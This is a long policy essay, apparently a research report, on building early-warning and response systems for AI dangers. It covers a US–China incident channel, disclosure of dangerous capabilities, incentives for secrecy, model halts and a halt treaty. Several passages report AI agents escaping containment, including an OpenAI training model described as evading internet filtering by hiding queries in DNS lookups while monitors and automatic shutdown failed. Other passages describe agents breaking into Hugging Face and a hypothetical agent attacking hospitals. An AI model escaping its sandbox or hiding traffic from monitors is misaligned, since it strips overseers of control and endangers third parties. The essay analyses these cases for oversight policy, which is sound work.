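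The channel therefore has political backing at the highest level, but no published trigger, operator or response time. The asteroid system developed in the opposite order, and diplomats became involved last. Starting with the leaders could still work, because officials under orders may settle the details quickly. If they don't, the channel will first be tested in a real incident, and each side will have to decide on the spot whether a message is a warning, an excuse or a trick.

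According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche similarly warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

### A design for the channel

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has published provisional recommendations for such a channel in Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. The paper appeared after the May summit, before the two governments had agreed to set one up.

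They first explain why existing hotlines are not enough. A call on the telephone link between the American and Chinese militaries requires 48 hours' notice. The people who answer these lines are not AI specialists, so they might pass on a message correctly and still misjudge what it means. China has also left calls on the main Beijing–Washington hotline unanswered to show displeasure, first after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001.

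Karson and Koh would therefore give the new channel to civilian agencies, which they expect to be less exposed to political shocks than the armed forces. In one version, the State Department would run the American end with technical support from CAISI, and the foreign ministry would run the Chinese end with support from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. The State Department already hosts a centre for exchanging notices about nuclear weapons, so it has staff who do this kind of work.

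Under the proposal, an AI incident is a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The definition excludes gradual problems and incidents that one state has clearly directed against another. Officials would use the channel to share technical facts, not to assign blame or argue about AI policy. Taking part would be voluntary and create no enforceable duties.

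A three-tier framework would determine when each side uses the channel and how it works in each case. It draws on the distinction that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. Most messages would presumably be routine. Karson and Koh want regular exchanges outside emergencies to keep the channel working. During the 2025 asteroid warning, NASA had trouble finding the right contacts in its own government, which supports their proposal.

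If an AI agent escaped from an American developer's test environment and started breaking into hospital computers in China, Chinese engineers would see an attack coming from American servers. Under the design, the developer would tell CAISI, and the State Department would send China's foreign ministry a notice with the time, the addresses involved and the steps under way to stop the agent. Engineers at the Cyberspace Administration would compare the notice with what the hospitals were seeing. If the details matched, Beijing would have some reason to believe the attack was an accident.

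The example also shows where the design is most likely to fail. The reporting laws send incidents at American companies to state officials, so the federal government may not know about an incident it should pass on. Karson and Koh acknowledge that domestic reporting in both countries is underdeveloped, but argue that waiting for it to mature would take too long. That seems right, since domestic reporting and international warning can develop together. In the meantime, though, other countries will find it hard to tell whether a government that reports nothing has heard nothing or is hiding something.

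Excluding hostile acts is hard in practice because the receiving government may not know whether another state is behind an incident in its first hours, when the channel would be most useful. It would be safer to let either government send a notice about any urgent event, and to move the discussion elsewhere if the event turns out to be an attack.

Karson and Koh take seriously the worry that China would demand concessions in return for joining. They answer that neither government can use the channel to extract concessions if both think they need it, and they see signs that both do. Claude Mythos Preview appears to have made the Trump administration more concerned about frontier models, and China's national emergency plan now lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The September agreement suggests that Karson and Koh judged the politics correctly.

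### A clearinghouse for capabilities

A channel built around incidents would not carry warnings that a model can now do something dangerous. An earlier IAPS proposal, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, covers those warnings. Dual-use capabilities are abilities, such as finding flaws in software, that could cause serious harm but could also help people defend against it.

The process has three roles. A finder, who might be a developer or an independent researcher, discovers that a model has such an ability and reports the evidence. A coordinator inside the US government receives the report, under a legal duty or a voluntary arrangement, and decides whether it deserves attention. If so, the coordinator sends it to defenders, the agencies and companies that can analyse the danger and prepare for it.

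Anthropic itself chose which organizations got early access to Claude Mythos Preview. With a clearinghouse, a public body would also have received the evidence of what the model could do, and could have passed it to defenders that Anthropic had overlooked or did not know. Anthropic would probably still have understood the model's capabilities best, but it had no special knowledge of which hospitals or water companies were most exposed.

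IAPS wants Congress to appoint the coordinator and strengthen reporting requirements, and wants particular agencies to lead groups of defenders for each type of danger. It asks developers to accept reports from independent researchers, much as software companies accept reports of security flaws. It also recommends a common language for describing and sorting reports. The coordinator would need this to judge well which reports are important, because the proposal has no equivalent of the asteroid system's 1 percent threshold.

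Part of this now exists in a narrower form. The June 2026 order requires the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity, which will help industry find and repair vulnerable software. As Tanner and colleagues describe it, the clearinghouse handles the software flaws themselves. A report that a new model had made such flaws much easier to find, or could help someone design a pathogen, would need a different route.

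The IAPS proposal covers only American companies and the American government. Extending it abroad would mean deciding which foreign governments count as defenders. Giving every country the full evidence would be reckless if it explained how to get a model to do something dangerous. A coordinator could instead send most governments a short notice describing the danger and recommending precautions, and give the technical details only to those who need them to build a defence.

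### Who could pass warnings to everyone else?

Several international bodies could carry AI warnings beyond Washington and Beijing, but none is ready to.

| Possible host | Who takes part | What it offers | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its founding in 2024, including the US and Australia | Specialists who test models | China was not a founding member |
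| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts from all five UN regions | An authoritative yearly assessment | Far too slow for warnings |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 member states | The widest reach | Has a mandate for only one more session |
| OECD | 38 mostly wealthy countries, without China | A common format for reporting AI incidents | Limited membership |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries have signed its founding agreement | A Chinese-led forum, probably based in Shanghai | Still being set up, as an alternative to existing bodies |

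The national institutes are the closest equivalent to the asteroid calculation centres. CAISI has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests on Mythos Preview. If two or three institutes tested the same model separately, they could give other governments a result worth trusting. They would still need the developers' permission, and a grading system without China would have little influence over Chinese models.

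The UN panel has a different strength, its restraint on policy. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined to make recommendations in its first report, in July 2026, because they thought recommendations would politicize the evidence. The same restraint helps IAWN, which reports the danger and leaves the response to others. But the panel's main product is an annual report, and at the pace Kinniment and colleagues measured, AI time horizons would grow about tenfold between reports. The panel could help define what deserves a warning, but somebody else would have to send it.

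The Global Dialogue has the right audience. Its first session, in Geneva in July 2026, was the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 UN member states, according to Tanner and colleagues. The second will be in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet mandated a third. Countries cannot wait for the next session to be warned, so the UN would need a permanent office with an up-to-date list of contacts in each country.

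Such an office would not need many AI experts. It could forward notices from the national institutes, as the UN's outer space office does for IAWN, and adapt the OECD's reporting format for them. Forwarding notices would give the UN no power over anyone's models, though the US government might still object, given Kratsios's warning about global governance.

The alternative is to begin with the US–China channel and let others join later, which Karson and Koh's design allows. A good argument for starting small is that most serious incidents with frontier models will probably begin in one of these two countries. According to the UN panel's report, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent. But the damage may occur elsewhere, as it did in Australia. The two governments could partly address this without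 creating a new institution, by agreeing that if either learns that one of its models has broken into a system in a third country, it will tell that country too.

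## Why might companies and states withhold warnings about AI?

An agreement between governments to warn other countries is of little use if the company that first sees a danger keeps it quiet. This is the most serious objection to using the asteroid system as a model for AI. Anyone with a good enough telescope can see an asteroid, and nobody profits from the asteroid. But the first people to see a dangerous AI capability usually work for the company that built the model and hopes to sell it. Reporting the danger may delay the release and lead regulators to investigate.

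Companies and governments have several separate reasons for silence, and a rule that removes one may leave the others in place.

### Commercial secrecy

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described them as trying to convince investors that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models were not too dangerous. OpenAI nevertheless announced that week that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability. It still planned to release the model widely, but would at first limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers.

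Companies sometimes disclose dangers at awkward moments. But a warning that a model is dangerously capable also shows customers that it is capable, which is partly why sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. Disclosing a security failure has no such advertising value. Australia, for example, did not hear about the Medicare breach for months. If companies decide for themselves what to disclose, they may report impressive abilities too often and embarrassing incidents too rarely.

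Companies may also withhold warnings to protect legitimate secrets. The details that best explain why a model is dangerous may show competitors how to build a similar one, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting much of METR's evidence about the pace of Anthropic's research. But a government can issue a warning without those details, as long as it knows what the model can do and how sure the evaluators are. And if every developer had the same legal duty to report, reporting honestly would not put a company at a disadvantage.

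But a company that must report any dangerous abilities it finds has a reason to look less hard for them. The law would therefore have to require testing as well as reporting, and regulators would have to treat a company that reported a problem promptly much more leniently than one that hid it.

### When a warning helps attackers

A warning about a weakness in widely used encryption helps attackers find that weakness. This problem became public in December 2026, in a dispute over what AI models had discovered about cryptography.

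Anthropic had published some earlier discoveries freely. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how its researchers used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk.

Other discoveries were more serious. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the US government had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA asked them to pause this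 research, and all three did. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report, dates Anthropic's pause to October and Google's to November.

The secret was kept for months. On 28 November, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) discussed speculation that AI companies were withholding cryptographic results too dangerous to publish, and gave a reason to doubt it. The speculation was correct, but Cook had no way to check it, whereas someone who doubted a rumour about an asteroid could have looked for the asteroid.

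On 2 December, three federal bodies announced that American companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both could be true if the danger is some way off, but outsiders could not judge that without knowing which algorithms had the weakness.

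Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics and promptly reported them to the government. They named no algorithm and declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. Without those dates, outsiders cannot work out how long the public waited to be told.

The government did urge people to switch to post-quantum encryption, which rests on different mathematics and does not share these weaknesses. Such advice is probably the best answer to the problem, since defenders can act on it without learning how an attack would work. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned. But because the warning was vague, Bitcoin owners could not tell whether the weaknesses affected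 the mathematics that protects their coins, and Bitcoin's price fell sharply.

The delay may have mattered more. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that China's AI models are only 90 days behind American ones. If American models found the weaknesses by 31 August, on that estimate Chinese models could have found them by 29 November, three days before the public warning. The real dates are unknown, and even a capable model won't find the weaknesses until someone uses it to look for them. Still, large organizations can take years to replace their encryption, so a warning has to come well before rivals catch up. General advice in the summer to speed up the switch would have revealed very little.

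The NSA is now considering much stricter rules, including security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptographic work at AI companies and a right to see important findings first. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that this would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) also opposes slowing the research, though it supports careful disclosure. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

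Her distinction is useful for a warning system because holding back a method for a few months does not require anyone to stop looking for weaknesses. A pause in research makes more sense if the main worry is theft, since nobody can steal a result that does not exist. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear theft, and the companies are largely responsible for their own security. But a pause also stops the companies from finding more weaknesses that defenders need to know about.

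### National advantage

A warning about a new AI ability also reveals who has it. Once a rival learns that a hard problem has a solution, it can put more people to work on the problem, even if it knows nothing about the method.

The agency that receives a warning may want to exploit the weakness it describes. The NSA breaks foreign codes, so an unrepaired weakness can be valuable to it. No government has a comparable interest in an asteroid. In this case the NSA does seem to have put defence first, since it issued its public warning sooner than even the companies expected. But if it had a right to see every finding first, it would repeatedly face the choice between warning and exploiting, and would face it in secret. It would be safer if a civilian body such as CAISI received each report at the same time as the NSA and had the authority to warn defenders.

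Suspicion between the United States and China makes this worse. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their output. China called the accusation groundless. Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger". *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who is more hopeful. He argues that an alert system requires the two countries only to recognize that they share some vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first.

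Sun's argument is convincing for incidents. If an American AI agent is attacking Chinese hospitals, China will find out anyway, so the United States gains by explaining first. The argument is less convincing for capabilities, where silence might preserve an advantage. But a 90-day advantage is not worth much, and a country that hides one danger may later need its rival to warn it about another.

Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, questioned whether the two governments would use such a system effectively. Lim and Kok also point out that the American proposal gave private companies no role, although both governments would depend on them for information.

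### Could competitors be sued for warning each other?

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They claim that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow AI development, and that this would give subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

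Much of the evidence in the complaint is public. Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for the industry to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies said the same day that they agreed. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to slow down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation. On that reasoning, one company could probably tell another that its model can break into hospital computers, but agreeing to stop training whenever such a warning arrived would be legally risky. Asteroid thresholds combine a warning with an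 agreed response. AI companies may have to separate the warning from the response unless a government sets the response.

Even a warning with few details could worry lawyers, because facts about an unreleased model may reveal when a competitor plans to sell it. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported that the two companies tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results. But they tested only models that were already available to the public.

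Companies could reduce the risk simply by reporting separately to a public body, which would then warn the others without mentioning prices or release dates. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their cryptographic findings to the government, so this route already exists informally. Amodei also asked for government help in his September essay, writing that the government could mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them.

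### Calls that nobody answered

The history of hotlines between Washington and Beijing shows that a warning can also fail because the other side refuses to take it. Besides the calls China left unanswered after the 1999 embassy bombing and the 2001 mid-air collision, Karson and Koh describe two later cases involving the military telephone link. China left it dormant when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and again when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. China never formally suspended the link, but it cancelled several military dialogues in retaliation for Pelosi's visit, which made the link unusable in practice.

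In 1999 the country that had caused the harm called the country it had harmed and got no answer. Many AI incidents would follow the same pattern, with one government trying to explain to another the harm done by a model from its own country, so the channel might fail in the cases it is meant for.

A written notice would be less vulnerable than a call because engineers can check it against their own records even while their leaders refuse to reply. The governments could also agree beforehand that acknowledging a notice does not mean accepting the sender's explanation. Regular technical exchanges, which Karson and Koh recommend, might help too, because both sides would lose something by cutting them off. The record of four failures in 24 years looks somewhat worse than it is, because it includes only the failures that became known, and calls that prevented trouble would have attracted less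 attention.

### Secret satellites and fireballs

Asteroid science has had its own problems with secrecy. American military satellites that watch for missile launches and nuclear explosions also record fireballs, the bright flashes that small asteroids make when they break up in the atmosphere. Sometimes theirs is the only record. Scientific American describes a fireball near Papua New Guinea in January 2014 whose only known record came from a classified missile-warning satellite.

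For about 15 years, the US military gave scientists selected satellite data on fireballs. In 2009, Fox News' *Military covering up fireballs from space* reported that a policy decision had made the observations secret. The dispute began with a memo by Brigadier General Robert Rego of Air Force Space Command. In David's *Military Seeks Common Ground with Scientists on Fireball Data Flap*, Rego denied that the policy had changed and said he was tidying up a haphazard arrangement. The military seems to have worried mainly about light curves, which record a fireball's brightness over time and might reveal how sensitive the satellites are. Insiders said someone had made a light curve public the year before.

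Rego's staff then worked out a list of facts they could safely release. According to Live Science's *U.S. Military in Talks to Share Fireball Data*, the list covered each fireball's date and time, location, altitude, estimated velocity and approximate energy. NASA and the Air Force signed an agreement on 18 January 2013, four weeks before the Chelyabinsk explosion. They released data on the explosion soon after it happened. David reported that the agreement itself is classified. The light curves took much longer to release. JPL's *US Space Force Releases Decades of Bolide Data to NASA* (2022) announced their release for a public database that covered nearly 1,000 fireballs since 1988.

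Several things made this possible. The military had to keep secret how well its satellites could see, but it could still publish much of what they had seen. Rego said that collecting the data for scientists did not interfere with operations. There was also steady pressure from outside, as scientists complained, a member of Congress followed the matter, and the National Research Council recommended release in 2010. NASA was available as a civilian partner to publish the results. Even so, the first agreement came almost four years after Rego's memo, and the light curves came nine years after that. Updates stopped for a while in 2014 because budget cuts had left the military partner without enough staff.

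AI companies could adopt an agreed list of facts to report. For each dangerous ability, a developer might report the model version, what it did, how often it succeeded and which defences stopped it, while keeping its training methods secret. But separating safe facts from sensitive ones is harder for AI than for fireballs. The time and energy of a fireball reveal little about the satellite that detected it, whereas a mathematician who learns which encryption algorithm has been weakened knows where to start. Delays would also do more damage, because scientists can still learn from a fireball years later, but a warning about an AI model may be out of date within months.

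### What could replace an open sky?

Outside evaluators can learn the most about what a model can do if the developer gives them access. Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models, so evaluators with access only to public models would probably have missed them. Even evaluators with full access may miss some abilities, because they mostly find the ones they have thought to test.

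Outsiders can check some claims without any access to the model. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that a complete attack, such as the one on a weaker version of HAWK, is extremely easy to verify. Anyone given the code can see whether it recovers secret keys. The method could even stay secret if an evaluator created a new key and challenged the company to recover it. A correct answer would prove the ability while revealing almost nothing about how it works. Partial advances like the one on AES, which only make an attack faster, would be harder to check. A computer can check a formal proof of such a result, but experts still have to judge whether the proof addresses the right question.

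Whistleblowers can reveal things an evaluator would never see, such as a test result that managers suppressed or a break-in that nobody reported. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. But the cryptographic findings stayed secret for months even though people at three companies knew about them, and those who eventually spoke to Reuters did so anonymously. Some insiders may have thought secrecy was right, and legal protection would not have led them to speak. If the NSA introduces security clearances, speaking out could also become a crime, so the law would need to name an official who may receive classified complaints.

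Tracking chips and large training runs is the closest thing to using a telescope. Satellites can photograph big data centres, and chip makers know who bought their products. From an estimate of the number of chips, an outsider can calculate how long a training run would take:

time = operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second × share of that speed used)

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training uses 40 percent of that speed. A run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would take 250,000 seconds, or about three days. A photograph of a building that is busy all year cannot show whether the run took place. Tracking can therefore help estimate the most computing power a company or country could use for training, but not what the model can do or how efficiently the developer trained it. It might help more with code-breaking if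 a working attack needs enormous computing power, as the companies believe, though inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were calculating.

Confidential reporting with delayed publication works best for weaknesses that defenders need time to repair. The cryptography case roughly followed this pattern, but no public rule set how long the secrecy should last. A better version would have the company file a dated report with a public body, which would publish the report after a fixed period unless the body gave a reason for waiting longer. On the day of filing, the company could also publish a digital fingerprint of the report, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. People could later check what the company had known and when.

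Such a rule could not reveal a danger that the company never reported. It would also leave countries outside the arrangement unprotected during the delay. People worldwide rely on the same encryption, but Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement describes reporting the weaknesses only to the US government.

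## What could states do after a warning about AI?

Once governments know an asteroid may hit, they can try to deflect it or move people out of its way. AI has rough equivalents of both. Withdrawing a dangerous model or halting its training is like deflection, because it acts on the source of the danger. Repairing software and replacing weak encryption are more like evacuation, because they protect possible victims whatever happens to the model.

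The comparison fails in one important way, because other developers will probably build similar models later. A halt therefore mostly delays such models, and its value depends on what people do in the meantime.

In 2026, the US government and two AI companies each stopped or delayed frontier models. Their experience is the best evidence of how a halt works, although they were not responding to an international warning.

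### The June export order

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

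The order came quickly because it needed only a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department regularly sends private letters telling companies that they need a licence for particular exports, such as chip sales to certain Chinese buyers. It had never sent one this broad. The letter cited a power to control emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada soon sued.

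The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company believed someone had shown officials a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It says a demonstration the company reviewed turned up a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not tell whether it had stopped a serious danger or overreacted.

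Restoring the models took much longer than switching them off. On 26 June, a second letter allowed selected American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again. MeriTalk reported that the department lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic added safeguards against cyber misuse. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

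For the first two weeks, the order also took Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model away from people who were using it to defend important systems. Withdrawing an AI model can weaken the defences against other models, whereas deflecting an asteroid doesn't interfere with evacuating a city. An order that exempted defenders from the start would have avoided most of this harm.

### OpenAI's September pause

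On 20 September, during training, an OpenAI research model was trying to identify an article's author. It was supposed to have no internet access, but it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. *Behind OpenAI's Call to "Hit the Brakes"* (Luo, 2026) describes how the model hid questions inside address lookups so that a public chatbot would answer them. The model first tested this route by asking for the capital of France.

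OpenAI already had a procedure for such cases, which it had announced in August after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that monitoring tools would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff could not confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, they had to pause the run immediately.

The alert on 20 September came within 15 minutes, and someone acknowledged it three minutes later. Under the procedure, the run should have stopped about 45 minutes after the activity began. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Luo adds that staff were confused about whether to pause. A later review found earlier attempts to reach outside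 services that the monitors had not flagged correctly. The tool for detecting unusual DNS traffic did not cover this training environment.

OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and using them with tools, until 1 October. It did so on its own authority and announced the pause on 26 September. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left OpenAI to judge its own repairs. The company also decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model that had escaped.

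In November OpenAI described a stronger system. Its training now runs without internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *OpenAI Announces Safety Measures in Three Stages* (2026) reports. If it works this time, the automatic stop is the more important improvement, because much of the delay in September came before anyone gave an order.

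### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and its methods for making models behave as intended. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and that smaller-scale research would continue.

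A planned delay is easier to manage than an emergency stop, but it may not postpone dangerous capabilities for long. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that one company's planned six-week delay would postpone them by a median of only two to three days. The whole field need not be delayed by six weeks, since the company's competitors keep working and its own researchers still have plenty to do.

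### Which models can a halt reach?

| Measure | Who decided, and on what authority | How quickly it took effect | Would it stop a rival's model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export order, June | Commerce secretary, under export law | The same day | Not without another order, and not if the rival is outside US jurisdiction |
| OpenAI's pause, September | The company itself | Nearly three hours to stop the first run | No |
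| Anthropic's delay, November | The company itself | Planned in advance | No |
| Repairing software or replacing encryption | Whoever runs the systems at risk | Days to years | No, but it protects against any model that exploits the same weakness |

None of these measures can recall a model once its weights are public, because people can run downloaded copies on their own computers, where the developer can't shut them off. A halt therefore has to come before the weights are published. After that, governments can still punish misuse and help defenders.

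Restricting American models may also help foreign competitors. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, at the government's request, it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could give Chinese companies an advantage in developing and selling rival models abroad.

How much time a halt gains depends on who takes part. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, they estimate that the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The six-month estimate is about twice the 90-day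 gap that one of Reuters' sources mentioned in the cryptography dispute, so neither of those two figures is reliable enough to base plans on.

### How much time is there to decide?

An impact by asteroid 2024 YR4 would have come almost eight years after its discovery, but warnings about AI leave states much less time to act. In June 2026 an alliance of intelligence agencies warned that AI models able to overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses were months away (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*). ThreatBeat estimated that three to five months remained to strengthen computer systems before foreign adversaries used similar models at scale.

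AI incidents move even faster. OpenAI's agents took more than 17,000 actions in July before Hugging Face contained them. OpenAI did not realize for several days that its agents were responsible, so neither company knew whom to call during that time.

SMPAG could not work at this speed. In 2025 it took nine days to confirm that it was too early to recommend a mission against the asteroid 2024 YR4, and in an exercise about an imaginary asteroid it took 89 days to make recommendations. If a rival were 90 days behind in developing a dangerous AI ability, advice that took 89 days would leave one day to act before the rival caught up. In an incident like OpenAI's, a group like SMPAG would probably hold its first meeting after the damage was done.

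A committee can still be useful if it writes down beforehand what should trigger a halt, who may order one, and what happens next. Someone on duty then needs the authority to follow those instructions without calling a meeting. Written instructions are not enough, though. OpenAI's staff had a rule and a shutdown system, and neither worked as planned.

Fast decisions will sometimes be wrong, so the authority to act alone should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Pausing a training run for a few hours does relatively little harm, and a duty engineer could reasonably do it on suspicion. Withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of users does far more harm and should require better evidence, a senior decision and a stated condition for restoring access. The June order was a senior decision, but Anthropic received neither detailed evidence nor a clear condition to meet.

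### Proposals for deciding in advance

Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, wants the federal government to convene an AI risks council every week. In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), she describes a council where technical leaders from the main AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials to examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including what intelligence agencies know about Chinese models. They would then consider the most dangerous plausible explanation and what the government should do if it were true.

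Each meeting would produce a classified assessment that sets out the evidence for and against each scenario, the gaps in knowledge and some practical steps. It would go to one White House official, who could order more tests, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly argues that this would need no new agency or law. While she was in charge, her agency brought competing technology companies together to share information on cyber threats, although she admits this was hard and imperfect.

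Naming one responsible official is the best part of the plan, because SMPAG's procedure has no such person. Weekly meetings also suit capabilities, which may take months to spread, but they are too slow for an incident. The council is only American, however, and its assessments would be secret, so other governments would learn of a danger only if someone in Washington chose to tell them. The companies would also help judge their own models. They have the knowledge, but someone without a commercial interest should write the assessment.

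Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at the British think tank Chatham House are more pessimistic. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, they argue that rapid international agreement may become possible only after a crisis, so governments should prepare their response now. They point out that the 2007–08 financial crisis led to new international rules for banks and the Chernobyl disaster led to agreement on nuclear safety. In their case studies, governments did best when they could build on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring.

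Their recommendations include:

- draft treaties, with agreed limits on unacceptable AI risks, that states could adopt quickly
- formal emergency roles for national AI institutes, and domestic emergency powers with triggers set in advance
- technical means of shutting down models and distributing software repairs
- private lines of communication between diplomats and between experts

These preparations would be useful even without a disaster, since a national institute with an emergency role could also deal with smaller incidents. The paper seems somewhat too pessimistic about limited agreements. It came out in March 2026 and described talks on global AI governance as stalled by US–China competition, but six months later the two countries agreed to set up an incident channel. That channel carries information and doesn't oblige anyone to stop anything, so a defender of the paper could fairly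 reply that the difficult part remains undone.

### A treaty that includes a halt

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would start a halt without waiting for a warning. They think AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction, and that nobody yet knows how to make it safe. Their draft treaty would keep the halt in place until researchers solve that problem, which may take decades.

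The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council that could later admit other countries. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The coalition would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, and it would locate and monitor AI chips. Existing AI systems could stay in use.

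The limits are low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Some models that anyone can already download were trained with more computation than the limits allow. One is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

Enforcing such limits would require constant monitoring. The example data centre in the discussion of chip tracking, with 100,000 chips, performed 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second. At that speed, a forbidden run would take

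10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 25,000 seconds

which is about seven hours. A run large enough to need approval would take just over four minutes. Inspectors who visited once a month could easily miss either, so the monitoring would have to be on or around the chips at all times.

The treaty deals with the shortage of time better than the other proposals, since nobody would have to recognize a dangerous ability and act on it within weeks. But countries would give up the benefits of more capable AI whether or not a particular model was dangerous. Scher and colleagues accept this, along with losing the American lead, the risk of leaking secrets to inspectors and some risk of helping authoritarian governments. They also acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist.

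### The case against standing international powers

At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security and keep the technology under human control, but China's account of their meeting includes no specific mechanism. An international body would most often need to consider American models, and it could not halt them without American consent.

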